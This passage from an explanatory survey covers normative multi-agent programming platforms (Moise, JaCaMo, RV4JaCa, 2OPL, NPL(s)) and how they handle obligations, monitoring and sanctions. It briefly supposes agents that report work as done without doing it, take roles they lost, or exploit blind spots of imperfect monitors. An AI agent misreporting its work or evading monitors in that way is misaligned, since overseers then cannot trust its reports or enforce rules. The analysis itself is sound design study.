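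This causes less delay than the queue at OrgManager because different artifacts can work in parallel, so ten teams writing ten papers don't have to wait for one another. Within a busy scheme, however, requests still have to wait their turn, and each one requires a copy and an interpreter run even if the artifact refuses it. An agent that kept submitting invalid requests could therefore delay the other agents in its scheme without changing the record.

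A more basic limit is that the copy contains only the artifact's own data. If the operation "submit" also emailed a paper to the conference, restoring the copy would erase the organisation's record of the submission without recalling the email. The moise-lang documentation defines a failure as an unacceptable set of facts "that should be reverted", and leaves the reverting to the surrounding software.

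The designer therefore has to place the check before the outside action. Boissier and Hübner suggest linking organisational artifacts to the artifacts that give agents access to resources. A door, for example, would open only after the organisational artifact had accepted the request to enter. This works for any resource that agents can reach only through an artifact, but it cannot stop an agent from sending email from its own account.

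Rollback also has nothing to undo when a violation comes from the passage of time, because no operation caused it. In Hübner's monitoring scheme, one norm produces a failure if the editor takes on a duty to sanction and misses the deadline. If the artifact follows the published procedure literally, and the overdue obligation remains among its facts, it will refuse every other operation in the scheme until the editor carries out the sanction.

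### A translation without a proof

Six formal rules define how NPL norms and obligations behave, giving programmers a precise standard for writing an interpreter. But a NOPL program means what the designer intended in Moise only if the translation from Moise to NOPL is correct, and Hübner and colleagues leave the proof of that to future work.

The published material contains small discrepancies that such a proof might have exposed. One concerns obligations that lapse and return. In the paper-writing example, the editor's obligation to write the title by Tuesday at 10:00 lapses when the sixth writer joins. If the sixth writer leaves at 11:20, the formal rules create a new obligation, due on Tuesday at 11:20, but the interpreter's published loop reactivates the old one with its original deadline. The difference is only 80 minutes, but if the overcrowding had lasted until Wednesday, the loop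 would have revived an obligation whose deadline had already passed, and the editor would have been in violation immediately.

Another discrepancy affects the sanction. Neither mission in the monitoring scheme carries any duties until both have an agent, so an editor that takes only the sanctioning mission has no obligation to sanction anybody. The designer's list has a norm that makes the editor take the reward mission when a writer fulfils a certain obligation, but this norm is missing from the complete program that Hübner's translator produced in 2013. Under that program, the editor could fulfil its obligation at 11:40, as in the table, and then do nothing without violating any norm.

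Hübner acknowledges that the translation covers only part of Moise. For example, it has no rule for the links between roles, so the generated program does not check communication links, which the OrgBox did. NPL also assumes that the norms are consistent, so the programmer or the translator must ensure that no norm requires what another makes impossible.

The evidence that the system works is an implementation and worked examples. In the demonstration from MOISE, Bob creates the group and two schemes, one after the other, and Alice and Carol join as writers. Carol ignores the obligation to take the references, but this causes no difficulty because Alice takes them. None of the three tries to gain anything by breaking a rule. Hübner and colleagues call the interpretation of the translated programs efficient, but neither conference paper reports response times, the number of agents an artifact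 can serve, or a comparison with S-Moise+.

They also leave open what should happen when an organisation changes its norms at run time. Loading a new program into an artifact is easy, but the old program may have created obligations that are still active. If the team raised the limit on the writing mission to six at 11:30, it would seem reasonable to drop the editor's duty to respond to the sixth writer, but a writer's duty to finish a section should presumably survive. The software has no general way to tell the two cases apart.

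## JaCaMo: agents, environment and organisation in one platform

An organisational artifact can display an obligation, but the work gets done only if an agent notices it and acts. JaCaMo is an open-source platform that connects agents to these artifacts. It combines three older platforms, from which it takes its name: Jason for programming the agents, CArtAgO for the environment and Moise for the organisation. Boissier, Bordini and colleagues presented it as a way to program all three parts together in *Multi-agent Oriented Programming with JaCaMo* (2013). Most earlier platforms covered only one or two of these parts, and developers had to build the connections themselves.

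### What each part contributes

Jason is a language for BDI agents. It extends AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao proposed in 1996. A Jason program lists an agent's initial beliefs and goals, along with plans of the form

event : context <- body

An agent can carry out a plan's body when the plan's event occurs and its context is true. The event is usually a new belief or a new goal. Jason's interpreter repeats a cycle in which it updates the agent's beliefs, reads its messages, picks an event, looks for a plan that fits and carries out one step of one plan. Because each cycle covers a single step, an agent can work on a long task and still react to changes.

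CArtAgO provides the artifacts, which programmers write in Java. Besides the organisational artifacts, these can be anything agents share, such as an auction, a database or a control panel for a human user. Artifacts belong to workspaces, which may run on different machines, and an agent perceives only the artifacts it has chosen to focus on. Moise supplies the roles, schemes and norms that the organisational artifacts apply.

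Santi, whose doctoral thesis describes the platform, explains how concepts in one part correspond to concepts in another:

| Outside the agent | Inside the agent |
|---|---|
| An artifact's operation | An action the agent can take |
| An artifact's observable property | A belief |
| A goal of the organisation | A goal the agent may adopt |

JaCaMo makes the first two connections automatically, but the third depends on the agent. When the price on an auction artifact changes, for example, every agent that focuses on the artifact gets a new belief without the programmer writing code to fetch it.

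Linking the organisation's goals to the agents' plans also depends on developers using the same identifier in both, as Boissier, Bordini and colleagues explain in *Dimensions in programming multi-agent systems*, a 2019 overview in the *Knowledge Engineering Review*. If the organisation has a goal called plumbing_installed, the agent needs a plan for a goal of that name. People who write agents for somebody else's organisation must therefore learn its vocabulary, unless the two sides agree on a translation.

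### From an obligation to a plan

Suppose that a company's agent has committed to installing the plumbing in a new house, and other companies have just finished the roof, windows and doors. The obligation then takes the following path:

1. The artifact that manages the scheme records that the earlier goals are complete. Its interpreter creates an obligation for the company to achieve plumbing_installed within six days.
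2. The artifact publishes the obligation as an observable property that contains the agent's name, the norm, the goal and the deadline.
3. The company's agent focuses on this artifact, so the obligation becomes one of its beliefs. Jason treats the new belief as an event.
4. Jason looks for a plan that responds to this event and whose context is true.
5. If there is one, the agent carries it out.

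Hübner (2017), in *Organisation Oriented Programming with Moise*, gives typical plans for this purpose. In shortened form, the one for achieving a goal is

```
+obligation(Me, Norm, achieved(Scheme, Goal, Me), Deadline)
    : .my_name(Me)
    <- !Goal;
       goalAchieved(Goal).
```

The first line matches any new obligation to achieve a goal. The second checks that the obligation is addressed to this agent, because the artifact shows everyone's obligations. In the body, `!Goal` makes the agent adopt the goal and look for a plan to install the plumbing. When that plan succeeds, `goalAchieved` reports this to the artifact, which marks the obligation as fulfilled.

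This plan is part of the agent's program, so the agent's programmer decides whether the agent obeys. Without the plan, the agent would believe that it had an obligation and do nothing about it. If the programmer added a condition to the second line, such as `& profitable(Goal)`, the agent would fulfil only profitable obligations. If the programmer deleted `!Goal`, the agent would report the plumbing as installed without doing the work, and the artifact would accept the report.

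JaCaMo includes a library of obedient plans, but its use is optional. Boissier and colleagues state in the 2019 overview that the platform does not regiment agents' behaviour. It does regiment changes to the organisation's records. Boissier, Bordini and colleagues (2015) explain in their tutorial, *Multi-Agent Oriented Programming (with JaCaMo)*, that the artifacts usually refuse invalid requests for roles and missions. Changing an agent's plans cannot bypass these refusals.

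Jason agents are more trusting of direct requests from other agents. When one agent asks another to achieve something, the receiver adopts that goal unless its programmer has arranged otherwise. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that this default assumes full cooperation. In an open society, a programmer would have to make the agent check who sent each request.

### Building a house

JaCaMo's standard example is a house-building project. An agent called Giacomo, acting for the owner of a plot, hires companies through auctions and then coordinates their work through an organisation. The table takes its prices from the 2015 tutorial and its roles and time limits from an earlier course, *Practical Session Programming Multiagent Systems* (Boissier, Bordini and colleagues, 2013). Tasks with the same step number can run in parallel.

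| Step | Task | Role | Maximum price | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare the site | Site preparation contractor | 2,000 | 1 week |
| 2 | Lay the floors | Bricklayer | 1,000 | 4 days |
| 3 | Build the walls | Bricklayer | 1,000 | 2 weeks |
| 4 | Build the roof | Roofer | 2,000 | 4 days |
| 4 | Fit the windows | Window fitter | 2,500, including doors | 2 days |
| 4 | Fit the doors | Door fitter | See windows | 2 days |
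| 5 | Install the plumbing | Plumber | 500 | 6 days |
| 5 | Install the electrical system | Electrician | 500 | 2 days |
| 5 | Paint the exterior | Painter | 1,200, including interior | 1 week |
| 6 | Paint the interior | Painter | See exterior | 4 days |

Giacomo will therefore pay at most 10,700, and the house takes 40 days if every company uses all its time.

For each of the eight contracts, Giacomo creates an auction artifact that shows the task, the maximum price, the lowest bid so far and the bidder's name. Companies look for the auctions that interest them and call the artifact's only operation, `bid`. One company in the tutorial undercuts the current bid by 150 but never goes below its own minimum. If its minimum were 300, it would open the plumbing auction at 350 and respond to a rival's bid of 320 by bidding 300. After five seconds, Giacomo reads the winners from the artifacts.

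The artifact enforces some of the auction's rules. It ignores a bid that does not beat the current one, and it takes the bidder's name from the platform, so a company cannot bid in a rival's name. But the published code has no lower limit and requires no deposit, so a company could bid zero, win every contract and never turn up to do the work. The artifact also does not close the auction. The five-second limit exists only in Giacomo's plan, so the artifact would still accept a bid after that. In an exercise from the 2013 course, students add a closing operation, after which any further bid fails.

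For the building phase, Giacomo sets up a group and a scheme and asks the winners to take the roles they have won. Once they have committed to their missions, the scheme's artifact issues the obligations in the order shown in the table. At each step, the company's agent carries out the work by calling an operation on another artifact, a simulated house.

When an agent tries to take a role, the organisation checks the number of places and compatibility with other roles, but not the auction results. A company that lost the plumbing auction could therefore try to become the plumber before the winner did. If it succeeded, the artifact would refuse the winner because the only place was taken.

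In their 2015 tutorial, Boissier and colleagues describe an extension that could close this gap, though they call it ongoing work. It adds count-as rules, which treat an event in the environment as a change in the organisation. One such rule automatically gives the winner of a closed auction the corresponding role. Another counts preparing the site on the simulated house as achieving the organisation's goal "site prepared", so the company doesn't have to report it. If the designer also stopped accepting reports from the agents, a company could no longer claim work it had not done. On a real building site, however, a sensor or an inspector would have to supply the event.

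No agent in the published example breaks a rule. Both the 2013 course and Mines Saint-Étienne, a French engineering school that teaches with the example, describe the agents as benevolent. Boissier and colleagues leave the difficult cases as homework: a malevolent agent that tries to take the wrong role, a company that neglects its tasks, and a version of Giacomo that responds to a violation by holding a new auction without the offender.

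### One problem, three solutions

A rule such as "the lowest bid wins" can be part of an agent's program, an artifact or the organisation. In the 2019 overview, Boissier and colleagues compare these options using the contract net protocol, in which an initiator announces a task, other agents bid a price for doing it, and the initiator chooses a bid.

In the first version, the agents do everything by exchanging messages. The initiator asks all agents for a price, waits two seconds and picks the lowest answer. Participants can respond as they like. In the example, one has a fixed price of 300, another quotes a random price, and a third answers only its friends. This needs no shared infrastructure, but the request also goes to agents with no interest in the task, and an agent that joins a second later misses it. Participants also cannot see one another's offers. If 20 participants each sent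 an offer to the initiator and to all the others, there would be 400 messages instead of 20.

The second version puts the offers into an artifact that displays the task and the best price so far. Agents that don't want the task can ignore it, and a newcomer can find it and bid before the deadline. Participants can also improve their offers, which turns the sealed bids of the original protocol into an open auction. The artifact compares the offers, which shortens the initiator's program but also moves part of the decision from the initiator to the artifact. An initiator willing to pay more for a reliable contractor would not see the other offers, because the artifact keeps only the cheapest. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge the loss of autonomy but suggest that it could be useful against malicious agents in an open system.

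The third version describes the protocol in Moise, as a scheme with three goals in sequence: call for proposals, bid and announce the winner. The initiator's role obliges it to call for proposals and announce the winner, and the participants' role obliges them to bid. Agents can read this description and work out how to take part, whereas the artifact's rules are hidden in its Java code. Designers can also reorder the goals without changing any agent's program.

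This version depends most on agents fulfilling their obligations. In the overview's example, the winners then carry out a sequence of tasks, and the second has a 30-minute limit. If its contractor does nothing, the third task cannot start. After 30 minutes the artifact signals the violation, but the scheme remains stuck until another agent responds. In the overview's sample solution, that agent blacklists the offender and marks the missing goal as satisfied in the organisation's record, although nobody did the work, so that the others can continue. The blacklist is also an artifact, which any agent can consult, but it harms the offender only if future hirers take it into account.

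Designers can oblige the hirer to blacklist defaulters, much as the editor in the paper-writing example had to respond to breaches. But the hirer's programmer decides whether the hirer obeys.

### The contest record

JaCaMo's most public test has been the Multi-Agent Programming Contest, in which teams of agents compete in a simulated world. It began in 2005, according to PUCRS's *First place in the Multi-Agent Programming Contest of 2016* (2016), a notice from the Brazilian university whose students won that year. Researchers had already entered teams of simulated cowboys built with Jason and Moise in 2008, and with all three platforms in 2009, before JaCaMo existed under that name. Teams that used JaCaMo or its parts later had the following results:

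| Year | Team | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | SMADAS-UFSC | 1st |
| 2013 | SMADAS-UFSC | 1st |
| 2013 | LTI-USP | 3rd |
| 2014 | SMADAS-UFSC | 1st |
| 2016 | PUCRS | 1st |
| 2018 | SMART_JaCaMo | 1st |

The placings for 2012 and 2013 come from *Multi-Agent Programming Contest 2013*, and those for 2014 and 2018 from the organisers' notices, *Agent Contest 2014* (2014) and *MAPC 2018* (2018).

These wins are not all equally strong evidence for the platform as a whole. *SMADAS* (Zatelli, Uez and colleagues, 2013) describes the 2012 winner as built with Jason. The list of papers in the organisers' *Agent Contest 2013* (2013) shows that a year later the same team emphasised its organisation and environment, while LTI-USP presented its entry as based on JaCaMo. *Team PUCRS* (2018) describes the 2016 winner as a decentralised system that used JaCaMo and the contract net protocol to carry out logistics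 jobs in a simulated city. In *SMART-JaCaMo*, Cardoso, Krausburg and colleagues (2018) call their 2017 team "organization-based".

The 2015 tutorial uses LTI-USP's code to show what the organisation layer contributed. A coordinator agent created groups and schemes, and the other agents took roles and committed to missions. Boissier and colleagues say the layer let the developers define the strategy at a high level, assign goals by role, and change the team by changing the organisation.

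These benefits apply to a team whose members already want to cooperate. One group of programmers writes all the agents on a team, and an agent gains nothing by breaking its own team's norms. The contest therefore provides no evidence that the norms would restrain an agent written by outsiders. It is also hard to tell how much the organisation layer contributed to winning, since the teams also differed in strategy and skill. Some of the platform's developers competed as well. Jomi Hübner, who helped create Jason and Moise, was on the winning team in 2014.

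### Other uses and measurements

Researchers have also demonstrated JaCaMo in buildings and device networks. Sorici, Boissier and Picard (2011) used it to allocate rooms in a shared office, where needs and bookings change during the day. In 2012 Persson, Picard and colleagues applied it to governing machine-to-machine systems, according to Moise's publication list. The platform suits these applications because an artifact can represent a physical device, so a norm about a room can refer to the room's actual state. These demonstrations do not establish how well the norms work over months of daily use.

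Performance figures are scarce. Santi argues that JaCaMo makes programs cleaner and typically shorter, but acknowledges that an exact quantitative evaluation was not possible. According to the 2015 tutorial, one of Jason's settings allows thousands of agents to run on one machine. That figure covers only the agents, and a busy scheme could still slow down because its artifact handles one operation at a time.

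An operator who opened a JaCaMo system to strangers would also have to restrict what they could do. Agents can create and remove artifacts at run time, set up new organisations, and create or destroy other agents. This flexibility is useful to a single development team but dangerous if a participant is hostile. CArtAgO's role-based access control lets the operator specify which agents may use the artifacts in a workspace.

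### RV4JaCa: checking the messages

JaCaMo's organisational artifacts check the operations that agents perform on them, but agents can also send each other messages directly, bypassing these artifacts. AMELI's governors would check every one of these messages. In JaCaMo, an agent could fulfil all its obligations in the scheme and still ignore questions or answer them in the wrong order.

Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022), in *RV4JaCa*, fill this gap with runtime verification, a technique that compares what a program does while running with a formal description of what it should do. It costs less than model checking, but it finds only the errors that actually occur. RV4JaCa has four components:

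1. A "sniffer" observes all messages between agents.
2. An artifact converts each message into a standard data format and sends it to a monitor outside JaCaMo.
3. The monitor compares the sequence of messages with the rules and returns a verdict.
4. If there is a violation, the artifact adds a belief to a special monitor agent, which can warn the agents involved.

The researchers tried it on a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. A staff member talks to a chatbot, and an assistant agent consults other agents that check proposed allocations, look for better ones and query the database. The staff member may change the subject halfway through, leaving the agents with an unfinished task.

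One rule therefore concerns the human user. When the user asks the system to validate an allocation and gets a result, the user's next message must deal with that result, for example by accepting the allocation, rejecting it or asking for a better one. If the user asks about something else, the monitor reports a violation.

The other rule applies to any two agents. In simplified notation, it is

(question(a, b) answer(b, a))*

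where a and b stand for whichever agents are talking and the asterisk means that the pattern may repeat any number of times. If the assistant asks the database agent a question, a and b take their names, and the next message must be the database agent's reply. The designer doesn't have to change the rule when new agents join.

As printed, the rule is rather strict. If a user asks the assistant a question and the assistant has to ask the database agent before replying, the second question comes where the rule requires an answer. The monitor would apparently report a violation, even though everyone is behaving sensibly. A designer would have to send the monitor only some of the messages or write a rule that allows for consultations.

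RV4JaCa detects violations but doesn't prevent them, so the receiver may already have acted on an improper message when the warning arrives. The agents' programmers must decide how to recover. Engelmann and colleagues present the hospital system as a proof of concept with two rules. They don't report how long the checks take or how often users or agents broke the rules. Each message requires a request to an external program, so the delay could matter in a system with heavy traffic.

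The monitor has access to the content of messages, so rules can cover what agents tell each other as well as when they communicate. It does not have access to the agents' beliefs or plans. Engelmann and colleagues hope to check agents' "state of mind" in future. This would be feasible for Jason agents, whose beliefs and goals are explicit, if their owners allowed it.

### The platform in 2025 and 2026

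The JaCaMo project still maintains its documentation. The guide for application developers specifies Java 21 or newer, and the *Hello World* tutorial shows version 1.3.0. JaCaMo is also still used for teaching. Mines Saint-Étienne (2025) allowed students to reuse code from the house-building example in a course project that ran from November 2025 to January 2026.

The hospital system connects JaCaMo to Dialogflow, a Google natural-language service that classifies what a user wants. The result is passed to Jason agents, which do the reasoning. A language model could handle the conversation instead without changing how the agents respond to norms.

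A language model could also control an agent. Hübner notes that organisational artifacts do not require any particular agent architecture, so such an agent could join an organisation if a programmer connected it to CArtAgO. It would receive the same obligations as a Jason agent and call the same operations. But Boissier and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 overview that building JaCaMo on specific languages limits how easily it works with other technologies. JaCaMo's ready-made plans for obeying obligations work only in Jason, so the programmer would need another way to make the model act on its obligations.

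## 2OPL and NPL(s): letting agents break rules and sanctioning them

In JaCaMo, an agent that neglects an obligation is penalised only if another agent decides to respond. Researchers at Utrecht University designed a language, later called 2OPL, in which the penalty is automatic. In NPL(s), a 2024 extension of the language behind JaCaMo's organisational artifacts, agents detect violations, choose sanctions and apply them. Both languages allow agents to break rules and be sanctioned for it.

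### The objection to AMELI

The Utrecht group presented its language partly as an answer to AMELI. In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues object that AMELI relies entirely on regimentation, which they say drastically reduces agents' autonomy. In *Orwell's Nightmare for Agents?*, Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer also write that agents can never violate AMELI's norms. They add that these norms mostly prescribe procedures, such as which message to send next, whereas their own language describes how things should be, for example that everyone on a train has a ticket.

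The objection holds for most of AMELI's rules, including those on who may speak when and who may enter a scene. But the duty to pay after accepting an offer is also a norm, and in Esteva and colleagues' design a buyer can fail to pay without penalty. So agents can violate some of AMELI's norms, and the platform has no response when they do. Dastani and colleagues criticize S-Moise+ for lacking such a response, and that criticism would have been more accurate for AMELI than the objection above.

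One reply to the objection is that some markets need rules that agents cannot break. If an auction accepted a late bid and fined the bidder afterwards, the fine would not give the lot to the buyer who should have won it. Noriega argues that interactions need structure when unknown agents can join or when their autonomy may have undesirable effects, and an auction open to strangers' software meets both conditions. Regimentation also takes away less autonomy than the objection suggests. Tinnemeier and colleagues point out that a regimented agent can still attempt a forbidden action, which the system doesn't carry out. A bidder in AMELI still controls its goals and strategy.

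The better practical argument for sanctions is that prevention can inconvenience everybody. Dastani and colleagues give the example of a railway station that lets passengers onto the platform unchecked to avoid queues. In other cases prevention is hardly possible. *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, gives the example of motorway speed limits, which nobody could regiment without speed bumps.

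### How the Utrecht language imposes a fine

The language separates two kinds of fact. Brute facts describe the environment, such as "the passenger is on the platform". Normative facts are judgements about it, such as "a violation has occurred". Counts-as rules lead from brute facts to normative ones, and sanction rules lead back, from a violation to a change in the environment. In simplified notation, the station program of Dastani and colleagues is

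```
Effects of actions:
    enter : not on platform            -> on platform
    buy   : no ticket                  -> ticket
    board : on platform, not in train  -> in train, not on platform

Counts-as rules:
    on platform, no ticket  =>  violation
    in train, no ticket     =>  forbidden

Sanction rules:
    violation  =>  fined 10
```

The word "forbidden" stands for a special marker that the system never allows to become true. Whenever an agent acts, the interpreter works out the new brute facts and applies the counts-as rules to them. If the result contains the marker, the action does not take place. Otherwise the interpreter applies the sanction rules and updates the environment. A passenger who starts outside the station without a ticket might have the following history:

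| Action | Brute facts that would result | Judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | On platform, no ticket | Violation | The passenger enters and gets a fine of 10 |
| Board | In train, no ticket, fined 10 | Forbidden | The passenger stays on the platform |
| Buy | On platform, ticket, fined 10 | None | The passenger gets a ticket but still has the fine |
| Board | In train, ticket, fined 10 | None | The passenger boards |

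The violation disappears when the passenger buys a ticket, because the interpreter recomputes the judgements after every action. The fine is a brute fact and stays until something removes it. It is only an entry in the program's record until another component charges the passenger's credit card. Since the record is a set of facts, adding an identical fine while the first is still there would change nothing.

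Designers can easily switch between prevention and punishment. In their introduction, Dastani and colleagues describe boarding without a ticket as a more serious violation with a higher fine, but their program makes it impossible. To punish it instead, a designer only has to replace the marker with an ordinary violation and add a sanction rule.

The system imposes fines automatically, without an enforcing agent. Dastani and colleagues compare this to automatic traffic control, in which a ticket follows the offence without a police officer. This avoids the risk in ORA4MAS that an enforcing agent is lenient or idle. But it assumes that the organisation observes every action and determines its effects, and the programmer must also have a reference to each agent's executable program. A market whose participants run agents on their own computers could meet these conditions only by routing every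 action through something like AMELI's governors.

The timing of the checks also matters. *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) contrasts an "autocratic" society, which applies the norms after every action, with a "liberal" one, whose monitor runs separately from the agents. In a liberal version of the station, a passenger could enter without a ticket and buy one before the monitor's next check, which would then find no violation.

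They then express regimentation and enforcement as properties that a model checker can test. Enforcement here means that a violation with a matching sanction rule eventually leads to the sanction. The autocratic version guarantees regimentation, but enforcement needs a separate check because a sanction can itself cause a violation. Suppose owing a fine with an empty account counts as a further offence. The interpreter adds the fine after applying the counts-as rules, so it would not register this offence until some agent acted again.

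### Deadlines and roles

The station program checks one moment at a time. Tinnemeier and colleagues observe that it could not express "a passenger ought to buy a ticket while on the train", because nobody can tell whether the passenger has complied until the journey ends. They therefore add roles and operators for time, such as "until" and "eventually". Sanctions in their version can also be rewards. Agents are free to break rules, but the organisation continuously watches whatever they do in its environment. They acknowledge this drawback in their title with the phrase "Big Brother".

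The version of 2OPL that Dybalova and colleagues use puts all the parts of a norm together. A norm has a label and a condition that activates it, followed by an obligation or a prohibition, which specifies the agent, the state to reach or avoid, a deadline and a sanction. In GeoSense, a game that mixes the physical and virtual worlds, a norm can prohibit a truck from entering a certain area, with a penalty of 500 points. The interpreter repeats four steps:

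1. It observes the agents' actions and updates the facts.
2. It creates an obligation or prohibition for each norm whose condition now holds.
3. It looks for obligations whose deadline has passed and for prohibited states that have come about.
4. It applies the sanction for each violation.

### When a fine is large enough

Whether a fine changes an agent's behaviour depends on its size, the chance of detection and what the agent gains by breaking the rule. Suppose that a ticket costs 2 euros and that the designer has opened the gate to the train, so a passenger without a ticket can travel and at worst pays the fine. If the passenger cares only about money, buying a ticket is worthwhile when

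chance of detection × fine > price of the ticket

The fine is 10 euros in the program above and 25 in the version by Aştefănoaei and colleagues. The expected cost of travelling without a ticket is then

| Chance of detection | Fine of 10 euros | Fine of 25 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 30% | 3.00 | 7.50 |

With a 10% chance of detection, the passenger buys a ticket only if the fine is 25 euros. The break-even chance is 20% for the smaller fine and 8% for the larger. If detection is certain, as it is in the Utrecht language, any fine above 2 euros is enough to make the passenger buy a ticket.

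A fine deters an agent less if the agent cannot pay it in full. A passenger with only 4 euros loses at most 4, whatever the official fine, and will buy a ticket only if the chance of detection exceeds 50%. Fines also do little to deter an owner who can keep sending new agents with nearly empty accounts, unless the operator requires a deposit or holds the owner liable.

It changes again if being caught also costs the offender the gain. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, use a simulation called Parking World, in which an agent crosses a grid of 25 cells and may stop illegally in the middle one. Stopping there is worth 0.5 if nobody notices and −1 if somebody does. With a chance of detection p, one stop is worth on average

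0.5 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 0.5 − 1.5p

which is positive only if p is below one third.

An agent bases its decision on the chance of detection it expects, which may be wrong. Meneguzzi and colleagues trained eleven agents on detection chances from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points, and then put them in a world where the chance was 50%. Agents that had expected too little enforcement did worse than they had predicted. By the formula, an agent that expected no enforcement would anticipate 0.5 from an illegal stop but get −0.25 on average. Such an agent learns of its mistake from the unexpected sanctions, but one that overestimates the risk never stops illegally and so doesn't find out that the risk is lower.

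Meneguzzi and colleagues conclude that an organisation could save money by watching newcomers closely, then less closely once they have learned to comply. Their evidence comes from a toy world where agents do not communicate. The approach would probably work less well on agents that share their experiences, or on an owner who runs many agents and compares their records.

### What a monitor cannot observe

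A fine cannot deter an offence that has no chance of detection. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) illustrates this with a road that has a speed limit of 60 mph. Cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, but the camera registers only whether a car is going faster than 70. The monitor can therefore detect the violation at 80, but it has to return "undefined" for both 60 and 70 because they produce the same reading. Raising the fine from 10 to 10,000 euros would not make it any more of a deterrent to a driver at 70.

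One remedy is to combine several imperfect monitors into one that misses nothing, as in work by Bulling and others that Alechina and colleagues cite. On this road, a second camera that could tell 60 from anything faster would supply the missing information. But extra equipment may be too expensive, and some things cannot be observed with any equipment.

Alechina and colleagues instead change the norm to fit the monitor. The original norm takes effect when a car passes position 1, forbids driving at 70 or 80 at position 2, and ends at position 3. Their method replaces each part with the closest condition that the camera can check, always erring in the driver's favour, so the new norm may take effect in fewer situations, forbid less and end sooner. In this example, it forbids only speeds above 70. Everyone who breaks the new norm has also broken the old one, so nobody gets an undeserved fine.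 They prove that any other norm with this guarantee would miss at least as many violations. Finding the best replacement can take exponentially longer as the norms grow, and they show that this difficulty is very probably inherent in the problem.

Rewriting a norm so that software can check it may also defeat the norm's purpose. In another of the paper's examples, a university requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. Software can hardly assess whether the feedback is proper. It can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the assignment, but a lecturer could pass this check with a few stock paragraphs.

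The two 2014 papers have different implications for what an organisation should disclose. Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. In the road example, that would mean telling drivers they can do 70 without being sanctioned. Meneguzzi and colleagues show why an organisation might prefer to keep agents uncertain. Secrecy about enforcement is hard to maintain in an open society that publishes its rules, because anyone can send in an agent to break them and see what the monitor detects.

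### Agents that weigh obligations

Sanctions influence only agents that take them into account. Utrecht's agent language 2APL, like Jason, gave agents no built-in way to do this. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) extended it to N-2APL, in which an agent considers its goals, obligations, deadlines and sanctions together before choosing its plans. The agent may decide to break a norm if complying would mean giving up something more important.

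In the N-2APL example, a researcher has agreed to review papers for a conference and will be blacklisted if the reviews are late. N-2APL turns this obligation into a goal with a deadline and a priority, which reflects how much the agent wants to avoid the blacklist. The agent then considers its plans from highest to lowest priority. It adds each plan to its schedule if all the scheduled plans can still meet their deadlines, and drops it otherwise. It also drops any plan that would break a higher-priority prohibition.

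Suppose that at noon on Friday the agent has a family emergency and two reviews to write, and can do only one thing at a time. The times are invented.

| Task, by priority | Time needed | Deadline | Two-hour emergency | Three-hour emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family emergency | 2 or 3 hours | 15:00 | 12:00–14:00 | 12:00–15:00 |
| Major conference review | 3 hours | 17:00 | 14:00–17:00 | Dropped |
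| Workshop review | 2 hours | 18:00 | Dropped | 15:00–17:00 |

If the emergency takes three hours, the agent cannot finish the major review by 17:00, so it writes the less important one and goes on the major conference's blacklist. It will not hand in the major review late, because it drops any plan that would miss its deadline. The agent reasons that the sanction is now unavoidable, so further work brings no benefit. A conference that still wants late reviews therefore needs another norm, with a further penalty for not delivering at all.

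A "social" agent gives all its obligations priority over its own goals, and a "selfish" one does the reverse. The selfish agent may incur every sanction in the system if pursuing its own goals prevents it from fulfilling any of its obligations.

N-2APL ranks goals and sanctions without giving them amounts, so it does not perform the expected-value calculation for fines. Avoiding one serious sanction takes priority over avoiding any number of lesser ones. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that norm-aware agents of this kind also implicitly assume the organisation will detect every violation. Using only a ranking keeps the agent's decisions fast. Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the best possible set of plans is NP-complete, so no known method stays practical as the number of plans grows. Their scheduler takes time proportional only to the square of the number of plans, but it may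 schedule one task when it could have scheduled two of equal importance.

Dybalova and colleagues connected N-2APL to 2OPL through a shared data store. When the organisation writes a new obligation or prohibition there, the store notifies the agent concerned. As far as they know, this was the first implemented system in which an organisation sanctions agents that can decide whether to comply. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), which cites N-2APL, presents another framework for reasoning about penalties.

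### Alice's fine

In 2OPL, each sanction is attached to a particular norm and the organisation imposes it. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, object that a central enforcer becomes impractical in large distributed systems, and that the right sanction may depend on the circumstances. Their language, NPL(s), adds separate sanction rules to the NPL used in the organisational artifacts. A norm can invoke these rules when an agent fulfils an obligation, fails to fulfil it or no longer has it. Several norms can share a rule, and a rule can contain exceptions.

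The paper's example has two norms and two sanction rules. In simplified form, they are

```
norm n1: value X is above 5
    -> Alice must reach her goal within 3 seconds
       if unfulfilled: apply rule s1

norm n2: Alice has a fine of X, and there is a multiplier C
    -> Bob must collect X × C from Alice within 2 seconds
       if unfulfilled: apply rule s2

rule s1: Alice is not in an emergency -> fine Alice X
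rule s2: remove Bob from the system
```

Suppose the value is 20 and the multiplier is 10. Alice has three seconds to reach her goal and fails. She has no emergency, so rule s1 records a fine of 20. That record activates the second norm, which gives Bob two seconds to collect 200. If he doesn't, rule s2 records that the system should remove him.

The interpreter only produces these records. A person, an agent or the environment has to carry out the sanction. The paper assumes that the environment can remove Bob, which ends the chain of enforcers at him. A sanction can also easily lapse, as in the example, where the second norm never applies if nobody has supplied a multiplier, and then nobody has to collect Alice's fine.

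Yan and colleagues divide enforcement into five capabilities, which a designer can distribute among agents. A detector notices behaviour that the norms cover, an evaluator judges it and chooses a sanction, and an executor applies the sanction. A controller then checks whether the sanction worked, and a legislator revises the norms. Each agent with the NPL(s) engine holds its own copy of the norms and applies them to its own beliefs. This removes the central bottleneck, but agents with different information may disagree about whether Alice broke a norm or had an emergency.

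### Sanctions in a yoghurt plant

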